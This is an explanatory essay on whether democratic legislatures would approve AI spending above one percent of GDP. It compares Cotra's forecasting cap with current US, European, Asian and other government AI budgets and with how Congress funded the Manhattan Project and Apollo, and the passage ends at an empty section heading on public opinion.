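# Would democratic legislatures spend more than one percent of GDP on AI?

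## What would it mean for a government to spend one percent of GDP on AI?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Developers build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems by running enormous computations on specialised chips, and the cost of those computations has risen for years. Forecasters who project this rise into the future have to decide where it stops, and they often choose about one percent of the GDP of the world's largest economy. They usually justify this limit by citing two American programmes, the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and Apollo, which put people on the Moon during the Cold War.

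For the United States, one percent of GDP is roughly $320 billion in 2026. The question is whether an elected legislature would approve that much AI spending in a single year without a visible military threat, meaning a war, an attack or a rival's open build-up that voters can identify. The condition matters because both precedents come from times of war or open rivalry.

### Where the figure comes from

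Ajeya Cotra used the one percent ceiling in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 draft report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The ceiling applies to spending on one training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. The report forecasts the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), which Cotra defined as AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using rough comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation, which depends on how quickly algorithms improve, how quickly chips get cheaper, and how much anyone will spend on a training run.

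Cotra expected the cost of the most expensive training run to rise from $1 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2040, doubling roughly every two years. She based the $100 billion figure on what companies could fund. The largest technology firms already held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash, and she thought they could borrow between a tenth and a half of their market value for a project this attractive. She based the upper limit on past government projects. Her note, reproduced in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, puts the Manhattan Project at about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and Apollo at about 3.6 percent, spread over its four peak years. From those totals she assumed a maximum of about one percent of the largest country's GDP for a single run. After reaching that limit, spending would grow only as fast as the economy,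 at about 3 percent a year.

The step from 1.7 and 3.6 to "about one" is a judgement, and it isn't based on how a legislature decides. Cotra also considered tying the cap to world output, since the money might come from multinational firms, but kept national GDP because it offered more reference points.

Small errors in the one percent cap would change a forecast only modestly. Doubling the cap buys as much extra computation as halving chip prices, which Cotra expected to happen every two and a half years. If the true ceiling were two percent, a forecast in which spending reaches the cap would be off by a few years. If it were a tenth of a percent, because legislatures refused to spend more and companies ran out of money, the same forecast would be off by about eight years.

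### How the spending forecast has held up

For a while Cotra's numbers looked too high. In 2022 Cotra wrote that a billion-dollar run by 2025 had become a little less likely because a market downturn had hurt technology companies. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that year, superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, gave a median forecast of $35 million for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. They expected that figure to double every 8.4 years, which implies about $300 million in 2050, roughly a thousandth of the one percent threshold. Hadshar noted in 2023 that actual spending had already passed the 2024 forecast.

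According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post that draws on data for 2020 to 2025, Cotra's forecasts were "pretty close" on the growth of spending and the price of computation. They were far off on algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30 percent a year, while the measured rate was about 200 percent.

That record supports the slope of Cotra's spending curve but can't yet support the cap, because the curve doesn't reach one percent of GDP until the 2040s. The error about algorithms also makes the cap less important than it looked in 2020. When algorithms get more out of each dollar of computing, developers may build transformative AI long before a training run needs $320 billion, so the cap matters most if progress turns out to be expensive.

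### The threshold in dollars

One percent of US GDP is about $320 billion or $325 billion, depending on which official projection is used, and the difference is too small to affect what follows. The White House's *Analytical Perspectives Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), part of the president's annual budget documents, projects GDP of $32.5 trillion for calendar year 2026, which gives the higher figure. The lower one comes from *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for Congress. It projects that federal spending in fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) will be $7,449 billion, or 23.3 percent of GDP, which implies GDP of about $32 trillion.

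One percent of US GDP, or $320 billion, is a little over 4 percent of all federal spending. It is also about four-fifths of the $404 billion that CBO expected the corporate income tax to raise in 2026. The federal deficit was already on course to reach about $1.85 trillion that year, and borrowing the full cost of an AI programme of this size would increase it by about a sixth.

One percent of GDP becomes a larger sum as the economy grows. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the latest quarterly release from the federal Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that GDP in current dollars grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent. A full year at that pace would add about $20 billion to the threshold. Under the White House projections, one percent of GDP would rise from $342 billion in 2027 to $532 billion in 2036.

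One percent of GDP is a much smaller sum in other democracies. Britain's GDP is roughly £3 trillion and Germany's roughly €4.5 trillion, so one percent is about £30 billion and €45 billion, or around an eighth and a sixth of the American figure at recent exchange rates. A British parliament that spent one percent of GDP on AI would commit the same share of its economy as Congress would, but buy far fewer chips. The United States is the main case here because Cotra's cap refers to the largest economy.

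### Budget authority, outlays and the length of a programme

Governments announce large sums more often than they spend them, and American budget law has separate names for the stages from approval to payment. An appropriation is a law that gives an agency budget authority, which is permission to commit a stated sum for a stated purpose, for example by signing a contract. Outlays are the payments, which can come long after the budget authority when a project takes years to build.

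The one percent threshold refers to outlays, the money a government spends in a single year. Suppose Congress gave the Department of Energy $400 billion of budget authority in one year to build data centres, and the department paid its contractors $80 billion a year for five years. The budget authority would equal 1.25 percent of GDP, but annual outlays would never exceed about 0.25 percent, so the programme would miss the threshold. The vote would still be strong evidence of what a legislature is willing to do, so both figures are worth tracking.

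A president's budget request comes earlier still, and it provides no money until Congress passes a law. The administration sent Congress its request for fiscal 2027 on April 3, 2026, and CBO then estimated how the proposals would change mandatory and discretionary spending. Congress sets discretionary spending each year in appropriations bills. Mandatory spending comes from standing law, as pensions do, or from money that Congress provides outside the annual bills.

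Headlines also tend to give the total for a programme's whole life, which can make it look larger than one percent of GDP when its annual cost is much smaller. A $500 billion AI programme spread evenly over ten years costs $50 billion a year, about 0.15 percent of GDP at the start and less than 0.1 percent by the end, because the economy grows. On the White House projections, Congress would have to spend about $4.3 trillion to reach one percent of GDP in every year from 2027 to 2036.

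Cotra's two precedents also shrink when their totals are averaged over the years they lasted, to about 0.3 percent of GDP a year for the Manhattan Project and 0.9 percent for Apollo. A legislature that spent more than one percent of GDP a year on AI would be going beyond the precedents that forecasters use to justify that threshold.

### A training run, a national project, or everything together

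"One percent on AI" could mean the cost of one training run, which is what Cotra capped. It could mean the full cost of a national AI project, a government-led and largely government-funded effort to build the most advanced AI, including salaries, buildings, power supply, trial runs and failures. Or it could mean the cost of all government AI programmes combined, including research grants, military systems, public data centres and the software that a tax office buys. From here on, the threshold refers to all government programmes combined unless the text states otherwise. Money that private companies spend from their own funds does not count towards it.

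The choice changes the answer considerably. Cotra guessed that a whole project costs between two and ten times as much as the computation for its final training run. A project with a run at the cap, $320 billion, would then cost between $640 billion and $3.2 trillion. Spread over four years, that is $160 billion to $800 billion a year, or between half and two and a half times the threshold. So at the low ratio, a government could pay for the largest training run in Cotra's forecast without spending one percent of GDP on AI in any year, while at the high ratio, one percent a year would fall far short.

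A government might also spend more than one percent of GDP on AI by putting it into hospitals, the armed forces and schools, while leaving the most advanced models to private firms. That would be an enormous public commitment, but a forecaster could infer almost nothing from it about the size of the next training run.

Counting all of a government's AI programmes together gives the most generous test, because the total is never smaller than any of its parts. If legislatures look unlikely to spend one percent of GDP in a year even by this count, there is no need to argue over which programmes belong to the national project. The narrower sums need to be assessed separately only if the total looks likely to reach one percent.

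### What the money would buy

Berg and Ho (2025), in the Epoch AI article *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how much computing power a national project could command. Their article followed a November 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Berg and Ho imagined the US government starting a project that would pool private companies' computing resources and invest the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They put those peaks at 0.4 percent and 0.8 percent, equivalent to $122 billion and $244 billion a year in the 2025 economy, both below the one percent threshold.

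The unit in the calculation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Berg and Ho took $244 billion a year for three years and set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware. They started from the performance of Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, and assumed that computing speed per dollar would rise 30 percent a year. They also assumed that the chips would run for 100 days at 40 percent of their rated speed, and that using less precise arithmetic would double the number of operations. The result is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

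As a check, they extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American customers and assumed that one project got most of that hardware. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their main estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend. That is roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Electricity did not seem to be the main obstacle. The chips would draw about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but power companies already planned to add more gas-fired capacity than that in 2027.

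By the first method, a budget of one percent of GDP would buy about a quarter more computation than Apollo's share of 0.8 percent, if chip prices held. Berg and Ho caution that extra demand could raise prices, that preparatory experiments take time, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. Their estimate also assumes a start in 2025, and a programme that Congress first funded in 2027 would finish later, though with better chips.

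Companies were already going to buy much of the hardware counted in the check, at a projected $230 billion a year. A government that pooled those chips, by agreement or by legal compulsion, might assemble the same project for much less than it would cost to buy them. A national AI project on the scale of Apollo could therefore exist while federal spending on AI stayed well below one percent of GDP.

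Berg and Ho assumed "ample investment and political support" because they wanted to find the physical limits, and they state that they are not predicting a national project. Their estimate shows what Congress could get for the money, but it is not evidence that Congress would vote for it.

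## How much do democratic governments spend on AI now?

Most large democracies spend less than a tenth of one percent of GDP on AI. In the United States, federal AI programmes other than weapons cost between $3 billion and $10 billion a year, or about 0.01 to 0.03 percent of GDP. South Korea spends far more than the rest, at nearly 0.4 percent. All these figures depend on what each government counts as AI. Headline totals are often much larger because they include money that no legislature has approved, or that the government hopes companies will spend.

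### Federal AI research

The fullest official count of US government spending on AI covers only research and development. It appears in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress from the White House body that coordinates science agencies. Each agency reports its spending on programmes mainly about AI and the AI share of its other computing programmes, such as robotics or data analysis. The total is $3.9 billion for fiscal 2024, $4.2 billion for fiscal 2025 and $2.8 billion in the president's request for fiscal 2026.

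Much of this money pays for using AI in other fields. The National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, had the largest share in 2025, about $1.26 billion, and more than three-quarters of that came from programmes whose main subject is not AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science outside medicine, had about $890 million, the Department of Defense about $855 million, and the Department of Energy, including its nuclear weapons agency, about $650 million.

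The 2026 request was a third below the 2025 level, but actual spending probably fell by less. On January 23, the president signed the law that funds the science and energy agencies for 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The law kept their budgets roughly level, with NSF receiving about $8.8 billion in both 2025 and 2026. There is no official total yet for the AI research that Congress funded in 2026, so the best available range is $2.8 billion to $4.2 billion.

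### The Genesis Mission

The best-known federal AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. It began at the Department of Energy, whose 17 national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade by connecting those supercomputers with scientific data, laboratory equipment and AI models.

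The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), a press release from July 22, announced that the effort would extend to more than 15 agencies, which will work on problems such as childhood cancer, planning the electricity grid and designing nuclear weapon components. Genesis buys computing power, but its aim is to apply AI to science, and private companies still build the most advanced general models. It is therefore not a national AI project in the sense that matters to forecasters.

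The White House did not break the $5 billion down by agency or year. GovCon Wire, a trade publication for government contractors, gives a partial breakdown in *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*. The Department of Defense expected to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. NSF committed $380 million to a network of automated laboratories, more than $80 million to data infrastructure and up to $100 million to datasets. The Department of Energy had invited applications for $293 million in research awards, and in July it selected 278 projects, most led by universities.

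Those items add up to about $2.4 billion, less than half the announced total. Congress had not yet appropriated the largest item, $1.3 billion for defence in fiscal 2027, when the White House announced it. Some awards will also take years to pay out, such as the larger Department of Energy grants, which are worth $6 million to $15 million each and run for three years.

The programme would fall far below the one percent threshold even if the agencies paid out the whole $5 billion in 2026. US GDP that year is about $32 trillion, so the spending would equal about 0.016 percent of GDP. The threshold is $320 billion, or 64 times as much. If the agencies spread the $5 billion evenly over two years, annual spending would be about 0.008 percent of GDP, and the threshold would be 128 times as much.

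Carl Coe, chief of staff at the Department of Energy, which runs Genesis, said in April that the programme needs "a lot more" funding, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* (2026). Coe said that some of the strictest budget cutters in both parties supported the programme, but he could not say how much it would need in total.

### New money and moved money

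Much of the Genesis money comes out of existing budgets. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Kratsios also said that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027.

The Department of Energy's request for fiscal 2027 shows how the shift works. The department wants $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support AI supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The department's *Budget in Brief* (2026) explains in a footnote that the money would come from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law. Congress approved those funds for other purposes, but the whole sum looks like an increase because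 the office received nothing in fiscal 2026.

The same request would cut funding for the department's Office of Science, the largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences, by $1.11 billion, or 13 percent. Most of the cut would fall on fields other than computing. The Department of Energy's more detailed *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* (2026) proposes cutting biological and environmental research from $854 million to $396 million, and the programme that covers chemistry and materials by $382 million. Advanced computing research, which is central to Genesis, would lose only about 1 percent of its $1.1 billion.

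The department's science spending would rise by just $99 million, or about 1 percent, after accounting for the cuts, the new $1.2 billion AI office and a small office for fusion energy. The AI office's money would come from the infrastructure law, not directly from the Office of Science, but the overall effect would be to replace other research with AI computing.

The administration wants to cut NSF's budget much more deeply, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). The $4.8 billion cut is nearly as large as the Genesis commitment. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Liu that Genesis was worthwhile but could not replace NSF, which had paid for decades of the research behind modern AI.

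None of the sums in the 2027 request had become law by mid-November. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its bills for the energy and science agencies on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year, and its last five bills on November 16. The *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields the committee wants to support at NSF and two other science agencies. That bill would provide $81 billion in total for the Commerce and Justice departments, NASA, NSF and several smaller bodies, which is about a quarter of one percent of GDP.

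Congress can fund a programme the size of Genesis by moving money between research programmes, but it could not fund one costing one percent of GDP that way. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the president's 2026 request contained $181.4 billion for all research and development, including military research. If Congress cancelled all of it and spent the money on AI, it would still be about $139 billion short of one percent of GDP. A programme of that size would need new borrowing, new taxes or cuts outside science.

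### Military AI and the problem of definition

An upper estimate of US federal AI spending in fiscal 2027, excluding weapons purchases, is about $10.4 billion. It assumes that spending on AI research stays at its 2025 level of $4.2 billion, that agencies spend the entire $5 billion for Genesis in one year, and that Congress approves the $1.2 billion for supercomputers. The estimate may count some money twice, because agencies may report the same grant both as AI research and as part of Genesis. The total is 0.03 percent of the GDP projected for 2027, and Congress would have to spend 33 times as much to reach one percent of GDP, or $342 billion.

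The administration's 2027 budget request includes a substantial increase for autonomous and unmanned systems, according to GovCIO Media's *FY27 Budget Maps Out Plans for Federal IT Modernization*. Adding the $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare brings total AI spending to about $65 billion, or 0.19 percent of GDP. The one percent threshold is only about five times that amount.

How much of the $54.6 billion to count as AI spending is a matter of judgement. A military drone needs an airframe, an engine, sensors, a radio link and often a warhead, and the software that steers it may be a small part of the price. A government can buy 100,000 drones without paying for any research into more capable AI or any chips to train it. Most of this money therefore has little effect on the size of training runs, but it is relevant to what Congress will approve under the name of AI.

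A still looser definition could include munitions such as Tomahawk and Patriot missiles, which guide themselves to their targets. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its bill for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, lists $47.2 billion for munitions. Counting that as AI would bring the total to about $112 billion, still only a third of the threshold. This definition is too broad to be useful, because older guided missiles have little in common with the systems forecasters have in mind. But it suggests how a government could one day pass one percent mostly by relabelling. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) gives that figure as the administration's total defence request, and less than a quarter of it would be enough to pass one percent if AI became a standard part of most weapons.

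Spending on electricity is also hard to classify. The Department of Energy has asked for $3.5 billion to increase the supply of power from coal, gas, nuclear and other plants, and one reason it gives is growing demand from data centres. Few people would call a coal plant upgrade AI spending, but a national AI project would have to pay for its own power.

None of these figures include secret programmes. The research council's tables have no separate line for the intelligence agencies, which certainly use AI. But secret spending would have to be close to $300 billion a year to bring the total to one percent of GDP. That is about a quarter of the Senate's bill for the whole military and intelligence community, which comes to nearly $1.1 trillion. The government could hide several billion dollars, perhaps tens of billions, but hardly $300 billion.

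### Other democracies

*Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025), a survey of national AI programmes, reports that the European Union was putting €1 billion a year into AI through 2027. That is about 0.005 percent of the EU's combined GDP of roughly €19 trillion. The figure excludes spending by member states. The Netherlands, for example, had invested €204.5 million, which would be less than 0.02 percent of Dutch GDP even if the government had spent it all in one year.

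EU institutions could not spend more than one percent of GDP on AI on their own under current rules, because the entire EU budget, including farm subsidies and regional aid, is only about one percent of the bloc's national income. Most of the money for a European programme of that size would have to come from national parliaments or joint borrowing.

In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI over several years. The headline total is about one percent of one year's EU GDP, but the Commission expected €150 billion of it to come from private investors. The remaining €50 billion was a target for public funds, and the European Parliament had not approved the money.

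Britain's plans are small by comparison. The 2025 Spending Review, which sets departmental budgets for several years, allotted £2 billion to the government's AI action plan, or £500 million a year over four years. That is about 0.017 percent of GDP a year. The money is meant to pay for public computing capacity, among other things, while private firms build most of the country's new data centres.

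Japan usually groups AI spending with semiconductor spending. In late 2024 the government announced more than ¥10 trillion of support for both by fiscal 2030. Some of this is loans, guarantees and equity investment, which the state may get back. The economy ministry's draft budget for fiscal 2026 contained about ¥1.23 trillion for chips and AI, or 0.18 percent of GDP. Only about ¥387 billion of that, or 0.06 percent of GDP, was for AI models, data and robotics.

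South Korea comes closest to one percent of GDP. President Lee Jae-myung told the National Assembly in November 2025 that the 2026 budget would provide 10.1 trillion won for AI, roughly three times the 3.3 trillion won in 2025. That is about 0.37 percent of GDP. About 7.5 trillion won was for training people and building infrastructure, including buying advanced chips, and the rest was for spreading AI through industry and public services. The Assembly passed the budget that December with its overall size almost unchanged.

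The South Korean government has also set up a 150 trillion won fund for advanced industries, with about 30 trillion won intended for AI over five years. Half of the fund is to come from government-backed bonds and half from private investors, and it will make loans, buy shares and support infrastructure. Counting the whole AI portion as public spending would add about 0.22 percent of GDP a year and bring the total to roughly 0.6 percent, still below one percent. That total would overstate the cost to taxpayers.

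For larger developing democracies, Bondarenko and colleagues listed $1.2 billion for the IndiaAI Mission and $4.2 billion for Brazil's national AI plan. India's programme runs for five years and Brazil's for about four, so they average around $240 million and $1 billion a year. Brazil plans to spend only $200 million of its total on a national language model.

### The sums compared

The table shows each programme's annual funding as a share of GDP. Where a government has given a total without a yearly schedule, the total is divided equally across the years, or counted in a single year if the period is unclear. The last column shows how many times larger the annual funding would have to be to reach one percent of GDP.

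| Country and programme | Sum | Period | Annual share of GDP | Legal status | Multiple needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, AI research | $2.8 billion | Fiscal 2026 | 0.009% | Requested; final total not published | 113 |
| United States, Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion | Unclear; treated as one year | 0.016% | Pledged, largely from agency budgets | 64 |
| United States, AI supercomputers | $1.2 billion | Fiscal 2027 | 0.004% | Requested, from unspent funds | 285 |
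| United States, autonomous warfare | $54.6 billion | Fiscal 2027 | 0.16% | Requested | 6 |
| European Union, central AI funding | €1 billion a year | To 2027 | 0.005% | Allocated from EU programmes | 190 |
| Netherlands | €204.5 million | Unclear; treated as one year | 0.017% | Committed | 59 |
| United Kingdom, AI action plan | £2 billion | About four years | 0.017% | Multi-year spending plan | 60 |
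| Japan, AI only | ¥387 billion | Fiscal 2026 | 0.06% | Draft budget | 17 |
| Japan, AI and chips | ¥1.23 trillion | Fiscal 2026 | 0.18% | Draft budget | 5 |
| South Korea, AI budget | About 10 trillion won | 2026 | 0.37% | Enacted | 3 |
| South Korea, industry fund for AI | 30 trillion won | Five years | 0.22% | Loans, equity and other support; half private | 5 |
| India, IndiaAI Mission | $1.2 billion | Five years | 0.006% | Approved programme | 170 |
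| Brazil, national AI plan | $4.2 billion | About four years | 0.05% | Announced plan | 21 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. South Korea's total covers programmes across the whole government, while the first American row covers only research and the British row covers a single action plan. A full count of American agencies' spending on AI software and services would narrow the gap with South Korea somewhat, but would close it only if it found more than $100 billion a year in uncounted spending.

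South Korea's budget is the strongest sign in these figures that a democracy might spend much more on AI. Its AI spending tripled in a single year, and tripling again would take it past one percent of GDP. The government presented the money mainly as a way to keep the country's industry competitive, although South Korea also faces a permanent military threat from the North. A second tripling would be much harder, because the first added about 7 trillion won and the next would add about 20 trillion. The United States would have to add more than $330 billion a year to its $10.4 billion to reach one percent.

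## How did the Manhattan Project and Apollo get their money?

Congress paid for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and neither cost one percent of GDP in any year. During the Second World War, a few congressional leaders helped the army hide the cost of the atomic bomb in its budget, and most members learned what they had paid for only after the bombing of Hiroshima. Congress funded Apollo openly, through public hearings and yearly votes, at the height of the Cold War.

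### What the two projects cost

The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which summarises a 1998 audit of American nuclear weapons spending. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later put the cost at about $2.2 billion, including another year of spending.

Estimates for Apollo differ more. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) uses a NASA total of $19.4 billion for fiscal years 1960 to 1973. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, a reconstruction from NASA budget documents, puts the total at $25.8 billion, mainly because it includes $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead. *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier 2019) describes the notes of an undated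 meeting at which NASA cost estimators tried and failed to agree on a figure.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4 percent of GDP in their most expensive years, according to the Congressional Research Service. Apollo's funding peaked at $3.0 billion in fiscal 1966. Berg and Ho use 0.8 percent for Apollo, but their figure covers everything NASA did, including planetary probes, weather satellites and aircraft research. NASA spent about $5.9 billion in fiscal 1966, roughly twice what Apollo received. The Congressional Research Service gives a lower NASA total, $4.5 billion, probably because it leaves out buildings and staff.

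Sources also disagree about when spending on the bomb peaked. Brookings gives 1944 and the Congressional Research Service gives 1946. The earlier date is more plausible because the project took 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year and, according to the Congressional Research Service, 1 percent of federal spending. Both figures can be right only if federal spending was about two-fifths of GDP, as it was in 1944 and 1945. By fiscal 1946 it had fallen to about a quarter.

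| Measure | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost at the time | $1.9 billion to 1945; $2.2 billion to 1946 | $19.4 billion to $25.8 billion, 1960 to 1973 |
| Cost in the peak year | About $0.9 billion | $3.0 billion (all of NASA: $5.9 billion) |
| Peak year as a share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% (all of NASA: 0.8%) |
| Total cost divided by one year's GDP | About 0.9% (GDP of 1945) | 2.4% to 3.2% (GDP of 1966) |

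The last row accounts for most of the higher percentages. Dividing the bomb's total cost by the GDP of 1945 gives about 0.9 percent, which is easy to mistake for an annual share. Dividing it by the much smaller GDP of 1941 gives 1.7 percent, the figure Cotra used. Her figure for Apollo averages 0.9 percent a year, which is more than all of NASA spent at its peak, probably because it spreads a thirteen-year total over four years.

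Even at its fastest, spending on the bomb would have come to only about half a percent of GDP over a full year. It had reached $100 million a month by mid-1944, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history by F. G. Gosling. A legislature that spent one percent of GDP on AI would be spending two and a half times the peak annual share of either project.

The gap looks even wider after adjusting for inflation. The Planetary Society puts the total cost of Apollo at $309 billion in 2025 dollars, and Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at around $37 billion in recent prices. One year of spending at the one percent threshold, $320 billion, would pay for all thirteen years of Apollo or eight Manhattan Projects.

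### Hiding the bomb in the army's budget

The first estimate for the bomb was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, roughly a fifteenth of the final cost. Wellerstein (2013) calculated in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 percent of the money spent went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and only 4 percent to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed them. The army didn't know which production method would work, so it built several huge plants at once.

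At first the Manhattan Project needed no new money from Congress, because the War Department could draw on funds it already had. According to Groves, whom Pry (2010) quotes in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, the army had to ask for new appropriations for fiscal 1945 and 1946, and it concealed them in requests for other things. Most of the money came through two accounts, one for the army's engineers and one called "Expediting Production".

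The army needed congressional leaders who could stop other members from asking questions. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, took General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, and Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime science, to meet the leaders of the House of Representatives. They met Speaker Sam Rayburn, majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin, so leaders of both parties knew the secret. Stimson went through past and expected spending, Marshall explained how the bomb fitted into the war plans, and Bush described the science. The three leaders approved the spending "without reservation", as Groves recalled, and promised to try to get the money into the coming appropriations bill.

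Stimson and Bush briefed four senators separately: majority leader Alben Barkley, minority leader Wallace White, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, the senior members of the subcommittee on military appropriations. Rayburn was to learn in advance where the army had put each request, and the House leaders would tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items.

The 1944 bill contained $800 million for the bomb under "Expediting Production". Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who traced the item, went through the floor debates in both chambers and found that nobody had asked about it (interview in Statecraft, *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*). The historian Barton Bernstein has criticised Edmondson's newspaper article for its errors and for presenting well-known history as a discovery (Lawyers, Guns & Money, *How Not To Do History, by The New York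 Times*, 2024). But the main facts don't depend on Edmondson, because Groves described the same arrangement and a War Department memorandum from the time confirms both accounts.

Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, wrote that memorandum (Patterson 1945, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*) in February 1945, when the secret was becoming hard to keep. He reported "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. The project employed 120,000 people, and members were hearing rumours of waste from their constituents. Two weeks earlier, Patterson had asked a House subcommittee, in closed session, for permission to move other War Department money into "Expediting Production". He told the members that the project had already cost $1.2 billion and refused to answer several of their questions, but they raised no objection.

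Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House military appropriations subcommittee, was harder to satisfy. He told Patterson that he had a duty to find out how the department was spending public money, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson suggested showing him what the army had spent on land, housing and roads, and letting a small group of trusted members visit the main sites. Engel eventually saw Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the army enriched uranium. Groves wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money, but Edmondson warns against taking all of Groves's stories at face value.

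The Manhattan Project's funding is a weak guide to how a legislature would vote openly in peacetime. Almost every member who voted for the 1944 bill thought it was an ordinary war budget. The few who knew about the bomb wanted to build it before Germany did, and they trusted Stimson and Marshall personally. Pry doubts that Congress could now show the same unity and trust, even against an equally serious threat, because it has become so partisan.

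Historians and reporters disagree about whether a government could keep such a secret today. Cynthia Kelly, founder of the Atomic Heritage Foundation, told Scientific American that keeping it from Congress and the press "would be impossible today". Edmondson is less sure, because senior members of the intelligence and defence committees still receive briefings that their colleagues don't, and tend not to talk about them. Some intelligence spending also remains hidden in the budget.

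Size is a bigger obstacle to secret funding than leaks. In its most expensive year, the bomb took about 1 percent of federal spending, within a war budget. By Brookings' figures, the United States spent about three times as much on tanks as on the bomb. One percent of GDP today is more than 4 percent of federal spending, and seven members of Congress couldn't hide that much from the other 528.

The way the cost grew is more relevant to AI. No one asked Congress for $2.2 billion in 1942. By the time Stimson went to Rayburn, the army was already building plants in Tennessee and Washington state, and a refusal would have meant abandoning them during a war. A government could reach a very large sum for AI in the same way, with each request building on the last. But in peacetime, legislators would see the running total and could stop approving more.

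### Apollo and the yearly vote

On May 25, 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to fund a Moon landing. In April he had asked his advisers for a programme with "dramatic results in which we could win". He warned Congress that the costs would be heavy, and asked for $531 million in the first year and an estimated $7 billion to $9 billion more over the following five years.

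According to a biography by Piers Bizony, cited on the website *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, NASA's staff first projected that Apollo would cost $10 billion, and then $13 billion. James Webb, who ran NASA, told Congress to expect more than $20 billion, and later joked that he had applied "an administrator's discount". The story is second-hand, but his figure was close to Apollo's direct costs, which the Planetary Society puts at $20.6 billion.

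This makes Apollo much better evidence than the Manhattan Project. Twenty billion dollars was about 3.5 percent of American GDP in 1961, and the same share in 2026 would be around $1.1 trillion. If Bizony's account is right, Congress knew that Apollo might cost that much and publicly started it anyway. But it approved the money one year at a time and could reduce it whenever it liked.

NASA's appropriation grew more than fivefold early in Apollo, from just under $1 billion for fiscal 1961 to $5.1 billion for fiscal 1964, although Congress gave the agency about $600 million less than Kennedy had requested for that last year. If federal AI spending outside weapons grew by the same multiple, from about $10 billion, it would reach roughly $55 billion after three years, or less than 0.2 percent of GDP. To reach one percent, it would have to keep growing at Apollo's rate for several more years,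 from a much larger base.

NASA's budget authority peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965. Its outlays peaked a year later, as contractors did the work and billed for it. Both had fallen long before Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon in July 1969, and the appropriation for fiscal 1969 was about $4 billion.

Spending fell partly because designing and testing a rocket costs more than flying it. Spending on a project like Apollo therefore tends to peak before the first mission. But Congress and the White House also chose not to give NASA another project of the same size. By then the war in Vietnam and poverty in American cities were competing for money and attention, and *Newsweek* wrote that spaceflight had come to look like "an embarrassing national self-indulgence". NASA noted in its 1973 budget proposal that Apollo had met its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required."

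### What Americans thought of the cost

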